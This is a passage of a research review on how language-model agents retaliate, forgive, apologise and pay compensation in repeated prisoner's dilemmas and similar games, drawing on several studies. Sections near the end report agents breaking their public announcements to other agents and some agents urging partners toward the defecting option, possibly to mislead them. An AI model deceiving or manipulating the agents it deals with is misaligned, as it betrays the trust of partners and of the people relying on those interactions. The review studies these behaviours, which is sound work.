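| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

Claude's answers exactly match Forgiver, the rule of defecting only after being exploited. GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger. Gemini's are closest to win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama's are closest to generous tit-for-tat. GPT-5's fall between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver.

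Four of the five models always retaliated at once, whereas the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' study often did not retaliate after a first defection. Most of the people who did retaliate did not cooperate in the next round, but Claude always did and GPT-5 did at least half the time. These two models were quicker than people both to retaliate and to offer cooperation again. The comparison is rough because the payoffs differed between the experiments.

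### One mistake between two copies

Pal and colleagues did not report how long two copies of the same model would take to return to cooperation after one defects by mistake. The recovery times and losses in the rest of this section are calculated from their probabilities and are not results from the paper.

For GPT-5, call the expected number of rounds until both players cooperate *n*. In the round after the mistake, the injured copy always defects. The offender cooperates with probability 0.54, in which case the two have swapped roles and again need *n* rounds on average. With probability 0.46 the offender defects too, and after mutual defection both copies always cooperate, so they need only one more round:

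*n* = 1 + 0.54 × *n* + 0.46 × 1

This gives *n* = 1.46 ÷ 0.46, or about 3.2 rounds. The 54% comes from 27 of 50 answers, and its 95% interval corresponds to about 2.7 to 4.0 rounds.

The table gives the results for all five models. The third column shows how many points the two copies lose in total compared with uninterrupted cooperation. The last column shows how many points per round a partner who always defects would earn against the model in a long game, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation.

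| Model | Rounds until both cooperate | Points the pair loses | Constant defector's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 26.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 1 per round | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | Never | 4 per round after the mistake | 1.0 |

When one copy of Claude defects against another by mistake, the two never return to mutual cooperation unless one of them makes another mistake. The copy that defected goes back to cooperating just as the other defects in retaliation, and they then swap roles every round.

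The name Forgiver comes from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, where players take turns to move. There, two copies of Forgiver recover from an accidental defection within three rounds. Pal and colleagues asked for simultaneous moves, so one player keeps apologizing in the same round that the other retaliates.

If a model never cooperates right after being exploited, two copies of it can return to mutual cooperation only after a round of mutual defection. The exploiter can therefore delay the return by cooperating in the next round. Two copies of GPT-5 would take turns exploiting each other forever, as Claude's do, if the exploiter always cooperated next, but they would recover in two rounds if it always defected. Llama is the only one of the five models that can skip the round of mutual defection, because the exploited copy sometimes cooperates in the next round.

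Llama takes slightly longer than GPT-5 to recover but loses fewer points. Its two copies spend most of that time taking turns exploiting each other, which loses the pair one point per round, whereas mutual defection loses them four. For the same reason, Claude's endless alternation is less damaging than GPT-4o's permanent withdrawal from cooperation.

Pairs of different models can do better or worse. Claude and GPT-5 would recover from a mistake in about five rounds, because GPT-5 sometimes defects a second time and breaks the alternation. With GPT-4o, Claude would keep cooperating every other round, and GPT-4o would exploit it each time. Claude would average half a point per round, while GPT-4o would average 3 points, as much as it earned before the mistake.

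A partner who always defects also earns 5 and 1 in turn against Claude or GPT-5. In an endless game, that averages exactly 3, so defecting gains nothing. If the game can end, defecting pays slightly more because the 5 comes first. This explains part of what Pal and colleagues found. All five models' strategies were Nash equilibria in endless games, meaning that a partner could do no better than by playing the same strategy. In games that lasted 100 rounds on average, only GPT-4o's and Llama's still were.

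Pal and colleagues also ran tournaments between the inferred strategies and concluded that Forgiver succeeds among language models. They report that Claude won 12 of the 15 tournaments, but in the detailed tables in their supplement, it came first or joint first in only seven. The tournaments are a poor test of repair because they included no accidental defections. In the tournament based on the original answers, GPT-5 beat Claude by 0.0001 points, and scores differed mainly because Gemini sometimes opened with a defection.

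### When the game may end, or cooperation costs more

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. A player gains less from restoring cooperation when the game is more likely to end, so forgiveness should fall gradually as that chance rises.

Claude did not change. Llama had forgiven 26% of defections, but it switched to grim trigger and stopped forgiving once the prompt mentioned an ending, even at a 1% chance. That chance hardly affects how much forgiveness is safe, which stays at about a third of defections, so Llama was probably responding to the wording.

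GPT-5 came closer to the expected pattern. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 86% of the time when the game had a 1% chance of ending, and 18% when the chance was 50%. But it cooperated only 54% of the time when the prompt didn't mention an ending. With a 1% chance of ending, two copies of GPT-5 would need about eight rounds to return to cooperation, because they would spend longer alternating.

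The supplement gives two conflicting sets of figures for Gemini and GPT-4o. When the game had a 1% chance of ending, GPT-4o cooperated after 34% of mutual defections according to one table and 82% according to another. It is therefore uncertain how these two models responded.

The researchers also changed the payoffs. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, an exploited player got 0, the exploiter got 10 + *x*, and mutual defection earned each player *x*. A player therefore gave up *x* points by cooperating, whatever the other player did. Claude kept to Forgiver for every value of *x* up to 9. GPT-5 gradually became less cooperative after a defection.

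GPT-4o's behavior changed abruptly between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. At *x* = 1, it cooperated after 94% of mutual defections, and two copies of it would recover from a mistake in 2.3 rounds. At *x* = 2, it cooperated after only 10%, and recovery would take over 100 rounds. The exact recovery time at *x* = 2 is very uncertain because it depends on five answers out of 50, but GPT-4o's refusal to forgive in the original game clearly depended on *x*.

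Llama's forgiveness rose and fell without following the cost. Nowak and Sigmund's formula for generous tit-for-tat gives a safe rate of 1 − *x*/10 in this game:

| *x* | Safe rate of forgiveness | Llama's cooperation after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 26% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% |

Llama could have forgiven far more often at *x* = 5 without inviting exploitation, but at *x* = 8 it forgave more than twice as often as was safe.

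### Two rounds instead of one

Pal and colleagues then included the last two rounds in the prompt, so a model could tell a single lapse from repeated exploitation, or a new defection from retaliation for the model's own defection. The table compares how long two copies of a model are expected to take to recover after one mistake.

| Model | One round visible | Two rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 rounds | 1.2 rounds |
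| GPT-5 | 3.2 rounds | 5.7 rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 rounds | Never |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |
| GPT-4o | Never | Never |

Only Llama recovered faster. It cooperated after 76% of the defections that followed mutual cooperation, but never after being exploited twice in a row. When it exploited the partner and the partner then exploited it, Llama always cooperated, which resembles accepting retaliation.

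This generosity makes Llama easy to exploit. Against a constant defector, it would settle into cooperating twice and defecting once, over and over. The defector would then average 3.7 points per round, more than it would earn from mutual cooperation. With one round visible, the same defector would earn only 2.7.

Claude became less forgiving and defected if the partner had exploited it two rounds earlier, even when both had cooperated since. After a mistake, two copies of Claude would alternate between mutual defection and one-sided exploitation, averaging 1.75 points each per round instead of the 2.5 they would earn by taking turns exploiting each other.

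### One sentence in the prompt

Adding one sentence about the goal had more effect than any of these changes. Pal and colleagues tried nine such sentences. The table shows the strategy closest to each model's answers, but many of the matches are approximate.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat |
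| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
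| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
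| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

It makes sense that the models defected when told to beat their partner, because that is a different goal from scoring well. It is more surprising that Claude moved from Forgiver to constant defection when instructed to maximise points, since the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points.

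Telling the models to maximise their points also lowered Claude's score. Claude averaged 3.0 points per round in the tournament between the five original strategies, but 1.4 when all five models had been given that instruction. Someone who deploys an agent could easily write such an instruction without meaning to rule out cooperation.

When told to be saints, four of the five models cooperated every time, even after being exploited, so a partner could have defected against them indefinitely. The fifth, Llama, retaliated every time it was exploited.

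Appeals to fairness changed how models behaved after exploiting a partner much more than how they behaved after being exploited. With the sentence about fair outcomes, GPT-5 always made amends but forgave only one exploitation in 50. Two copies of it would then take turns exploiting each other for about 50 rounds on average, whereas without the sentence they would recover in 3.2 rounds. Gemini forgave 96% of the time with the same sentence, so two copies of it would recover almost at once. The same sentence can therefore help one model repair cooperation and prevent another from doing so.

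### How far the answers can be trusted

Pal and colleagues asked the models for a single letter and no explanation. GPT-5 ran at a high reasoning setting, so it could still reason before answering, but the experiment does not show any model's reasons. The players also could not send messages, so a player that defected could not say that the defection had been a mistake.

The researchers called the options L and R to avoid words such as "cooperate". But L was the cooperative option and came first in every prompt, and Bin Tareaf's experiments show that the order can matter a great deal. A preference for L may have raised the cooperation rates, though it can't explain all the answers, since every model chose R in some situations.

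The researchers also chose settings that make answers more repeatable, so 50 identical replies show only that a model responds consistently to one prompt. Its answer can still change when the prompt is reworded.

The recovery times also depend on the assumption that two copies of a model answer independently. After mutual defection, both copies see the same prompt. If they always answered the same way, two copies of Gemini would recover in 3.4 rounds instead of 9.5.

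Finally, a model may follow a different strategy when it has no prospect of meeting the partner again. In a single-round version, Llama cooperated every time, Gemini cooperated 16% of the time, and Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated. This suggests that, for every model except Llama, cooperation in the longer game depended on the prospect of more rounds.

### Models in actual play

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had models play whole games in a tournament against 240 established strategies, with the same payoffs as Pal and colleagues. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models saw the full history and chose between options labelled "cooperate" and "defect".

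Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did as well as the best of these strategies. They describe the models as nice (they did not defect first), quick to retaliate, and generous. Four of Pal and colleagues' five models never forgave an exploitation immediately, but the two results are compatible because Singh and colleagues counted any cooperation right after a partner's defection as forgiveness, including cooperation after mutual defection. By that measure, Claude's Forgiver would forgive half of a constant defector's moves.

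Some partners also changed strategy mid-game. When a cooperative partner began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. If the partner was still defecting, the models were letting themselves be exploited again rather than repairing cooperation.

Singh and colleagues compared the models with ten people, but their text contradicts their results table. In the introduction, they write that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in the table the models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. They also write that people cooperated more after the change, but the table lists cooperation at 62% for people and 67% for the models.

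The payoffs in the table are also hard to interpret. Against partners who did not change strategy, models reportedly cooperated 81% of the time and earned 4.25, but a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.4 points per round, even if the partner always cooperates. The paper doesn't name the models it tested, so its comparison with people is weak evidence.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models. Some were newer than those Pal and colleagues tested, though newer versions have since replaced several of these too. The players knew the number of rounds and saw the whole history. Affonso randomised the order of the options and the letters labelling them. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, depending on the partner's last move, across ten games, four of them versions of the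 prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and considers it forgiving enough to prevent permanent mutual defection. But in a ten-round game, a player with a 4.5% chance of cooperating after each defection has only about a one-in-three chance of doing so even once in nine rounds. Opus 4.6 also looks much less forgiving than Claude Sonnet 4, which cooperated after every mutual defection in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

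These averages depend on which opponents a model faced. A model that faced many constant defectors had good reason not to forgive, and the figures don't separate these opponents from ones that defected only once. Affonso ran each frontier model only once against each scripted opponent in each game.

Llama 3.3 70B allows the most direct comparison because both studies tested it. In Pal and colleagues' original experiment, it cooperated at least 98% of the time after its partner had cooperated. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, less often than after a defection. The studies used different games, prompts and sampling settings, and either set of results alone would have been misleading about how Llama treats its partners.

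## Apologies and compensation between language model agents

Agents that exchange text, unlike the models in Pal and colleagues' experiment, can explain a defection or apologise for it. Whether this helps repair cooperation depends on what each agent does next. Experiments on people provide a benchmark because the researchers decided who received which message.

### Promises, apologies and lies between people

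In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a simplified trust game. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who would receive $18 and decide how much to return. The partner was fictitious, and returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the last five.

Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a note falsely promising $12. Before the third round, participants received an apology for taking so much, a promise to return $9 every time from then on, both, or neither. The table shows by how many percentage points each message changed the share of participants who passed the money. The figures come from a model fitted to the choices, and the last column is the model's projection beyond the end of the game.

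| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | +58 | +35 | +15 | 0 |
| Apology alone | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| Earlier lies, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −37 |

None of the apology's effects was statistically significant. The promise restored trust sooner, but the partner's good behaviour eventually had the same effect. The lies did lasting damage and made a later promise almost ineffective. Among people who had been lied to, the promise raised passing in round three by only about 7 points.

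Averaged over the message groups, a lying partner would have earned more than one who sent no message in the first two rounds ($12.10 versus $8.53 per round), but less over the next four ($3.95 versus $6.48).

Schweitzer and colleagues point out that their apology contained no explanation and no offer to make up for the loss, so a fuller one might have worked. They also ran the two apology-only groups later than the others. Their game made recovery easier than the ordinary trust game does, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept the money.

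### Why a cost makes an apology more convincing

If apologizing requires no sacrifice, a cheat can do it as easily as a partner who means it. *When it's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) includes such cheats in an evolutionary model of the prisoner's dilemma, where they offer fake apologies and continue to defect.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, worked out when a cost would tell the two apart:

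gain from one exploitation < cost of the apology < value of future cooperation

Suppose that exploiting a partner earns 5 points, each round of cooperation earns 3, and the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing after each round. A player who wants to cooperate can expect nine more rounds, worth 27 points, and would give up 10 points for an apology that saved the relationship. A player who only wants to exploit the partner once more would not, because the exploitation would earn only 5.

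The researchers tested whether the cost of an apology itself affects how people respond. They told 42 students that a partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen, then gave them all the same short apology. They told half that the partner had paid 500 yen to send it, and the other half that sending it was free. The fee went to the experimenter, so the students gained nothing from it. Those who received the paid apology still rated it as more sincere, and only 1 of 21 sent a complaint, compared with 7 of 21 who received the free one. The groups were small, and the apologies differed in more than cost, because the partner had supposedly composed the paid message but copied the free one from a list.

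An apology that seems sincere may still not lead to forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi asked people to imagine various offences and found that the cost of an apology was more strongly associated with how sincere it seemed than with forgiveness (*Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*).

The experiment most like those on language models comes from *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002). In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a programmed partner cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds, defected for several, and then apologised. In some versions it only proposed a return to cooperation, while in others it also offered to let the participant exploit it for one or two rounds. Apologies and explanations helped somewhat to restore cooperation, but these offers helped significantly more.

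In this game, each player earned 3.6 points from mutual cooperation, while a player who exploited a cooperator earned 4 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each round of amends therefore gave the offender 3.6 points less than a return to mutual cooperation would have, and the participant only 0.4 more. The participant had little material reason to prefer the amends, which fits the idea that the offender's sacrifice matters in itself.

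### Which models apologise, and for what

Ufeoshi and colleagues added apologies to a prisoner's dilemma played by language models in *From Apology to Action* (November 2026). They tested GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and paired each model only with a copy of itself.

The researchers began each game by telling both agents a made-up outcome, for example that the first had defected and the second had cooperated. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, both agents chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the game ended.

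The points were penalties, so lower was better. In the basic version, each agent received 2 points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received 10. Two other versions raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and one of these, the "harsh" version, also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

The researchers recorded 8,640 games. In 480 of them, the agents were told only about the round that had supposedly just ended. In another 7,680, they were also told about an invented earlier round and who had apologised after it. In the remaining 480, an agent that apologised could also take on part of its partner's penalty.

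GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, whether or not the partner had defected too, and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral apologised whether it had defected or cooperated. When it knew only the latest round, it apologised in all 30 games in which it had exploited its partner and in all 30 in which its partner had exploited it.

In one passage, the researchers write that without the earlier round, Claude apologised most often after mutual cooperation and after being exploited. But by their own figures, it apologised more often after exploiting its partner than in either of those cases. Claude apologised in 6 of 30 such games after being exploited, and its rate after exploiting its partner was 36.67 percentage points higher, or 17 of 30. After mutual cooperation, it apologised only in the harsh version, so in at most 10 of 30 games.

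The compensation experiment shows the same order more clearly. Claude apologised in all 30 games after exploiting its partner, in 10 after mutual cooperation and in 3 after being exploited. So it apologised mainly for its own defections, though less consistently than GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

Claude's behaviour also depended most on who had apologised before. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had supposedly apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%. A partner's failure to apologise back seems to have made Claude less likely to apologise again.

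### When the sender or the receiver defects

The table shows what happened after an agent exploited its partner and apologised but could not offer compensation. It combines the games with and without an earlier round.

| Model | Apologising agent cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

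An apology can fail because the sender defects again or because the receiver does not accept it. Mistral defected after about half of its apologies. Gemini cooperated after nearly every apology it made, but more than half of its partners defected. Counting only apologies, or only the apologising agent's next moves, would make Gemini appear excellent at repairing cooperation.

With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, however, both agents almost always apologised and cooperated after mutual defection. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 also returned to cooperation more easily after mutual defection than after one-sided exploitation.

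After exploiting its partner, Claude was more likely to cooperate if it had apologised (73% of the time) than if it had not (41%). Mistral showed the reverse pattern after mutual defection, cooperating 49% of the time when it had apologised and 94% when it had not.

The reasons agents chose from the list were no better as a guide. After exploiting a partner, agents on different models often gave "repair trust" as their reason for apologizing. In the games with an earlier round, about 74% of Claude's apologies with this reason led to mutual cooperation, but only about 23% of Mistral's did.

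A partner that defects after an apology has not necessarily rejected it. Gemini's most common failure looks the same as the first round of repair under Payback, the strategy in which the offender accepts one retaliation before both players return to cooperation, and the first round of endless retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. The researchers recorded only one move after each apology, so their results can't show whether cooperation would have resumed.

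### Paying for a defection

In the compensation experiment, an agent that apologised could move penalty points from its partner to itself. An agent that had exploited its partner had a penalty of 0 and the partner had 10, so a transfer of 5 would have made their penalties equal. The next table shows how often each model transferred points after exploiting its partner, and what followed those transfers.

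| Model | Games with a payment | Average payment | Payer cooperates | Partner cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Mistral gave compensation every time but almost never got cooperation in return. It also gave compensation in all 30 games after mutual defection, averaging 2 points, and both agents cooperated in only 8 of them. Both copies were in the same position in these games, so their compensation probably cancelled out.

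Gemini's results are the best evidence that a payment can help. When Gemini apologised without paying, it cooperated in all 22 games, but its partner cooperated in only 4. When Gemini paid, its partner cooperated in all 8 games. A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The partner's next move came after the payment, so the move can't have caused the payment. But the payment may not have caused the move either, because the agents chose when to pay. Gemini may have paid more often under payoffs that also made its partner more forgiving, or written more persuasive messages when it paid. In one message sent with a five-point transfer, for instance, Gemini described the payment as proof that it wanted to cooperate.

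Claude's results show the opposite pattern. Both agents cooperated in 3 of the 14 games in which it paid and in 9 of the 16 in which it only apologised. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07, calculated from these counts). GPT-5.5 paid every time but once, so there are too few cases without payment for a comparison.

The sender's loss was also less real than in the experiments on people. Ohtsubo and Watanabe's argument requires the sender to give up something of value. Here the agents gave up part of an invented score, and the new totals had no effect on the remaining round. The students in the human experiment believed that their partner had given up 500 yen.

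A payment resembles coaxing in the trust game, since in both cases a player gives something up and may win back a wary partner. But a trustee coaxes in response to a small investment by the other player, whereas these agents paid only after defecting themselves. The rules partly ensured this. An agent could take over only as many penalty points as its partner had, and a partner that had just exploited it had none, so an exploited agent could not pay anything.

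An exploited agent could still offer to restore cooperation, at some sacrifice to itself, by cooperating in the next round. When compensation was available, exploited GPT-5.5 agents did so in 58 of 60 games, Claude agents in 32, Gemini agents in 21 and Mistral agents in 1. The exploited agents had already seen the offender's apology and any payment, so some may have been accepting amends rather than making the first move.

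### Agents that recommend the wrong option

The researchers called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and some agents confused the two. Claude sometimes proposed that both agents choose Option A to lower both their penalties. In one game, it apologised for exploiting its partner, recommended Option A, and took on two of its partner's penalty points as a gesture of goodwill. Both agents then chose Option A.

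This confusion may explain why agents sometimes apologised after cooperating. An agent that mistakes Option A for the cooperative choice will read a round in which both chose Option B as mutual defection, and may apologise for it. If it then defects by choosing Option A, it may be trying to cooperate. In the compensation experiment, Claude apologised 13 times after mutual cooperation or after being exploited, and all 13 games ended in mutual defection. In the first experiment, Claude apologised for mutual cooperation only in the harsh version, which also made that outcome look worse than the other versions did, with a penalty of 5 for each agent.

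Mistral's apologies after being exploited fit the same explanation. With compensation available, it apologised and then chose Option A in all 30 of these games. An automated classifier judged that each of its explanations encouraged both agents to choose Option A. Its partner, which had defected in the supposed earlier round, chose Option B in 21 of the games.

Ufeoshi and colleagues leave open whether such messages show confusion, deliberate persuasion, or a lack of connection between writing a message and choosing a move. The agents had the table of penalties, so a confused agent must have misread or ignored it. A clearer description of the options might help a confused agent, but it would not stop one that was trying to mislead its partner.

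### Invented pasts and a single move

An agent in these experiments apologised for a choice it had not made. GPT-5.5 always compensated its partner, but it might rarely exploit a partner in actual play, in which case this would seldom matter. A model that chooses to exploit its partner to score well may also be less willing to give the points back than one that only reads that it did so.

The invented earlier rounds also affect the results for apologies without compensation. About 94% of the games used to calculate cooperation rates after apologies included an invented round, and each of the four possible outcomes appeared equally often. Some of the partners that refused Gemini's apologies had therefore read that Gemini had exploited them twice in a row, and refusing a second apology after that is different from refusing a first one.

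We also can't tell which words mattered, because the apologies often contained promises, such as a commitment to choose Option B in the next round. Among people, Schweitzer and colleagues found that a promise had a large effect and an apology had almost none. Researchers could test this on agents by assigning messages at random, as they did for people. Each agent would receive an apology, a promise, both or neither, and the partner's moves before and after the message would be the same in every condition.

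### Broken announcements over ten rounds

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for longer and also mixed different models. It compared what agents announced with what they did, but did not study apologies. Five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move.

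No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in one game and broke 61.9% of them in another. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. A model's record of keeping its word in one setting is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models' private plans had already described the different move more than 90% of the time.

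Agents sometimes broke an announcement by cooperating after they had said they would defect. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, which tempts each to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly all of their announcements by ordering the expensive meal, and everyone earned 2 points. Llama agents broke just as many, but they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned almost 3 points each, close to the result of full cooperation. As with the confused apologies, an observer would need to know both the message and the payoffs to judge what an agent had done.

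*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round versions of the same games. The models broke their public promises in 56.6% of cases, and most models usually did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning. However, the researchers had assigned these promises, so the models had not chosen to make them.

Some agents became more reliable over ten rounds. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diners' game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. After each round, the agents also rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. Claude's average rating rose from 1.00 to 2.92 in this game, and from 1.00 to 4.19 in a game about contributing to a shared fund, where its announcements also became more honest. So trust among these agents could recover after deception, at least by their own ratings. But the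 experiment had no comparison group that started honestly, so it can't show whether early deception does lasting damage to trust, as it did among people.

In groups that combined different models, the models also disagreed about whether an announcement was binding. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Ufeoshi and colleagues' agents always dealt with copies of themselves, which should interpret a message in the same way. An apology that GPT-5.5 accepts from another copy of GPT-5.5 may not work on an agent from a different company.

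## How the length of an agent's memory affects forgiveness

Pal and colleagues showed their models only one or two earlier rounds. A deployed agent may have a record of hundreds of interactions with the same partner, and a defection can stay in that record long after the partner resumes cooperating.

*The Memory Curse* tested how agents' behaviour changes as they see more of a game's history. Copies of seven openly available models played four games of up to 500 rounds, and the prompt showed the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and memory length three times. They told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, asked them to maximise their long-run payoff, and had them reason briefly before choosing.

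One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or pay it into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and the lower claimant takes a bonus from the other. The fourth was called a trust game, but both players chose between two options at the same time, so neither could coax the other.

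In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less with 80 past rounds visible than with two. The table shows four of the 28 combinations.

| Rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
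| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 82.8% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 57.6% | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 21.8% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 39.3% | 37.6% | 34.8% |

Fifteen of the 18 drops in cooperation were larger than 20 percentage points. The other three were all Mistral-7B's, and the smallest was three points. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of GPT-OSS-20B's drop came as the number of visible rounds increased from two to five, so even a fairly short record was enough to reduce cooperation.

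In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models cooperated less as their memory grew longer. The other five cooperated in almost every round once they could see at least one past round. The researchers call such combinations of model and game immune, but these games, like Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, contained almost no defections to forgive. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in one game, but its cooperation collapsed in another, which suggests that its steady cooperation did not come from a general willingness to forgive.

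### How one defection could fill the record

The proposed explanation starts with an unscripted defection. The models choose with some randomness, so an agent may occasionally defect while cooperation is going well, and its partner retaliates. When agents see only the last two rounds, both moves leave the prompt after two rounds of cooperation, but when they see the last 80, the moves stay there for 80 rounds. An agent that takes them as a sign of an unreliable partner defects again, which adds to the record until it is mostly defections. Language models also tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so a long list of defections may lead to another one even if the agent has not judged its partner unreliable.

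A longer memory can make it much harder for agents to clear a defection from their record. Suppose that each of two agents cooperates 90% of the time while it remembers any defection. If they remember only the last two rounds, they have a 66% chance of clearing the record over the next two. If they remember the last 80, the chance of clearing it over the next 80 is about one in 20 million, so it would practically never clear.

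The agents' written reasoning contains examples that fit this account. With two rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B responded to a defection by writing that it would cooperate to break the pattern. With 80 visible, it wrote that its partner always defected and that it had no reason to change its own move. In the public goods game with 20 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it would cooperate only after both other players had cooperated in the same round. If all three copies of the model follow that rule, none of them will be the first to cooperate.

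### Word counts, mixed memories and no reasoning

To look for the cause, the researchers counted words in about 378,000 pieces of reasoning. Words such as "betray", "risk" and "punish" were about as common with 80 rounds visible as with two, but words such as "trust", "mutual" and "sustain" became rarer. These cooperative words fell from 36 to 15 per thousand in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, but only from 42 to 38 in Llama 3.3 70B's. The researchers conclude that the agents lost their intention to cooperate rather than becoming more suspicious. However, agents that have been defecting for a hundred rounds have little cooperation to write about, so the change in wording could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

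Agents with different memory lengths also played each other. In the trust game, an agent that saw two rounds played a copy that saw 80. In the public goods game, one agent that saw two rounds played two copies that saw 80. The table shows how often each kind of agent cooperated.

| Model | Trust game, sees 2 | Trust game, sees 80 | Public goods, sees 2 | Public goods, sees 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
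| Gemma-3-12B | 38% | 18% | 64% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 5% | 38% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32% | 4% | 91% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 31% | 71% | 49% |

In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory always cooperated more, even though it had the less cooperative partner. But it was also always Player 1, and the payoffs depend on the player's role, which may explain part of the difference in cooperation. In the public goods game, where the payoff rules are the same for all players, the difference was large for only two of the five models.

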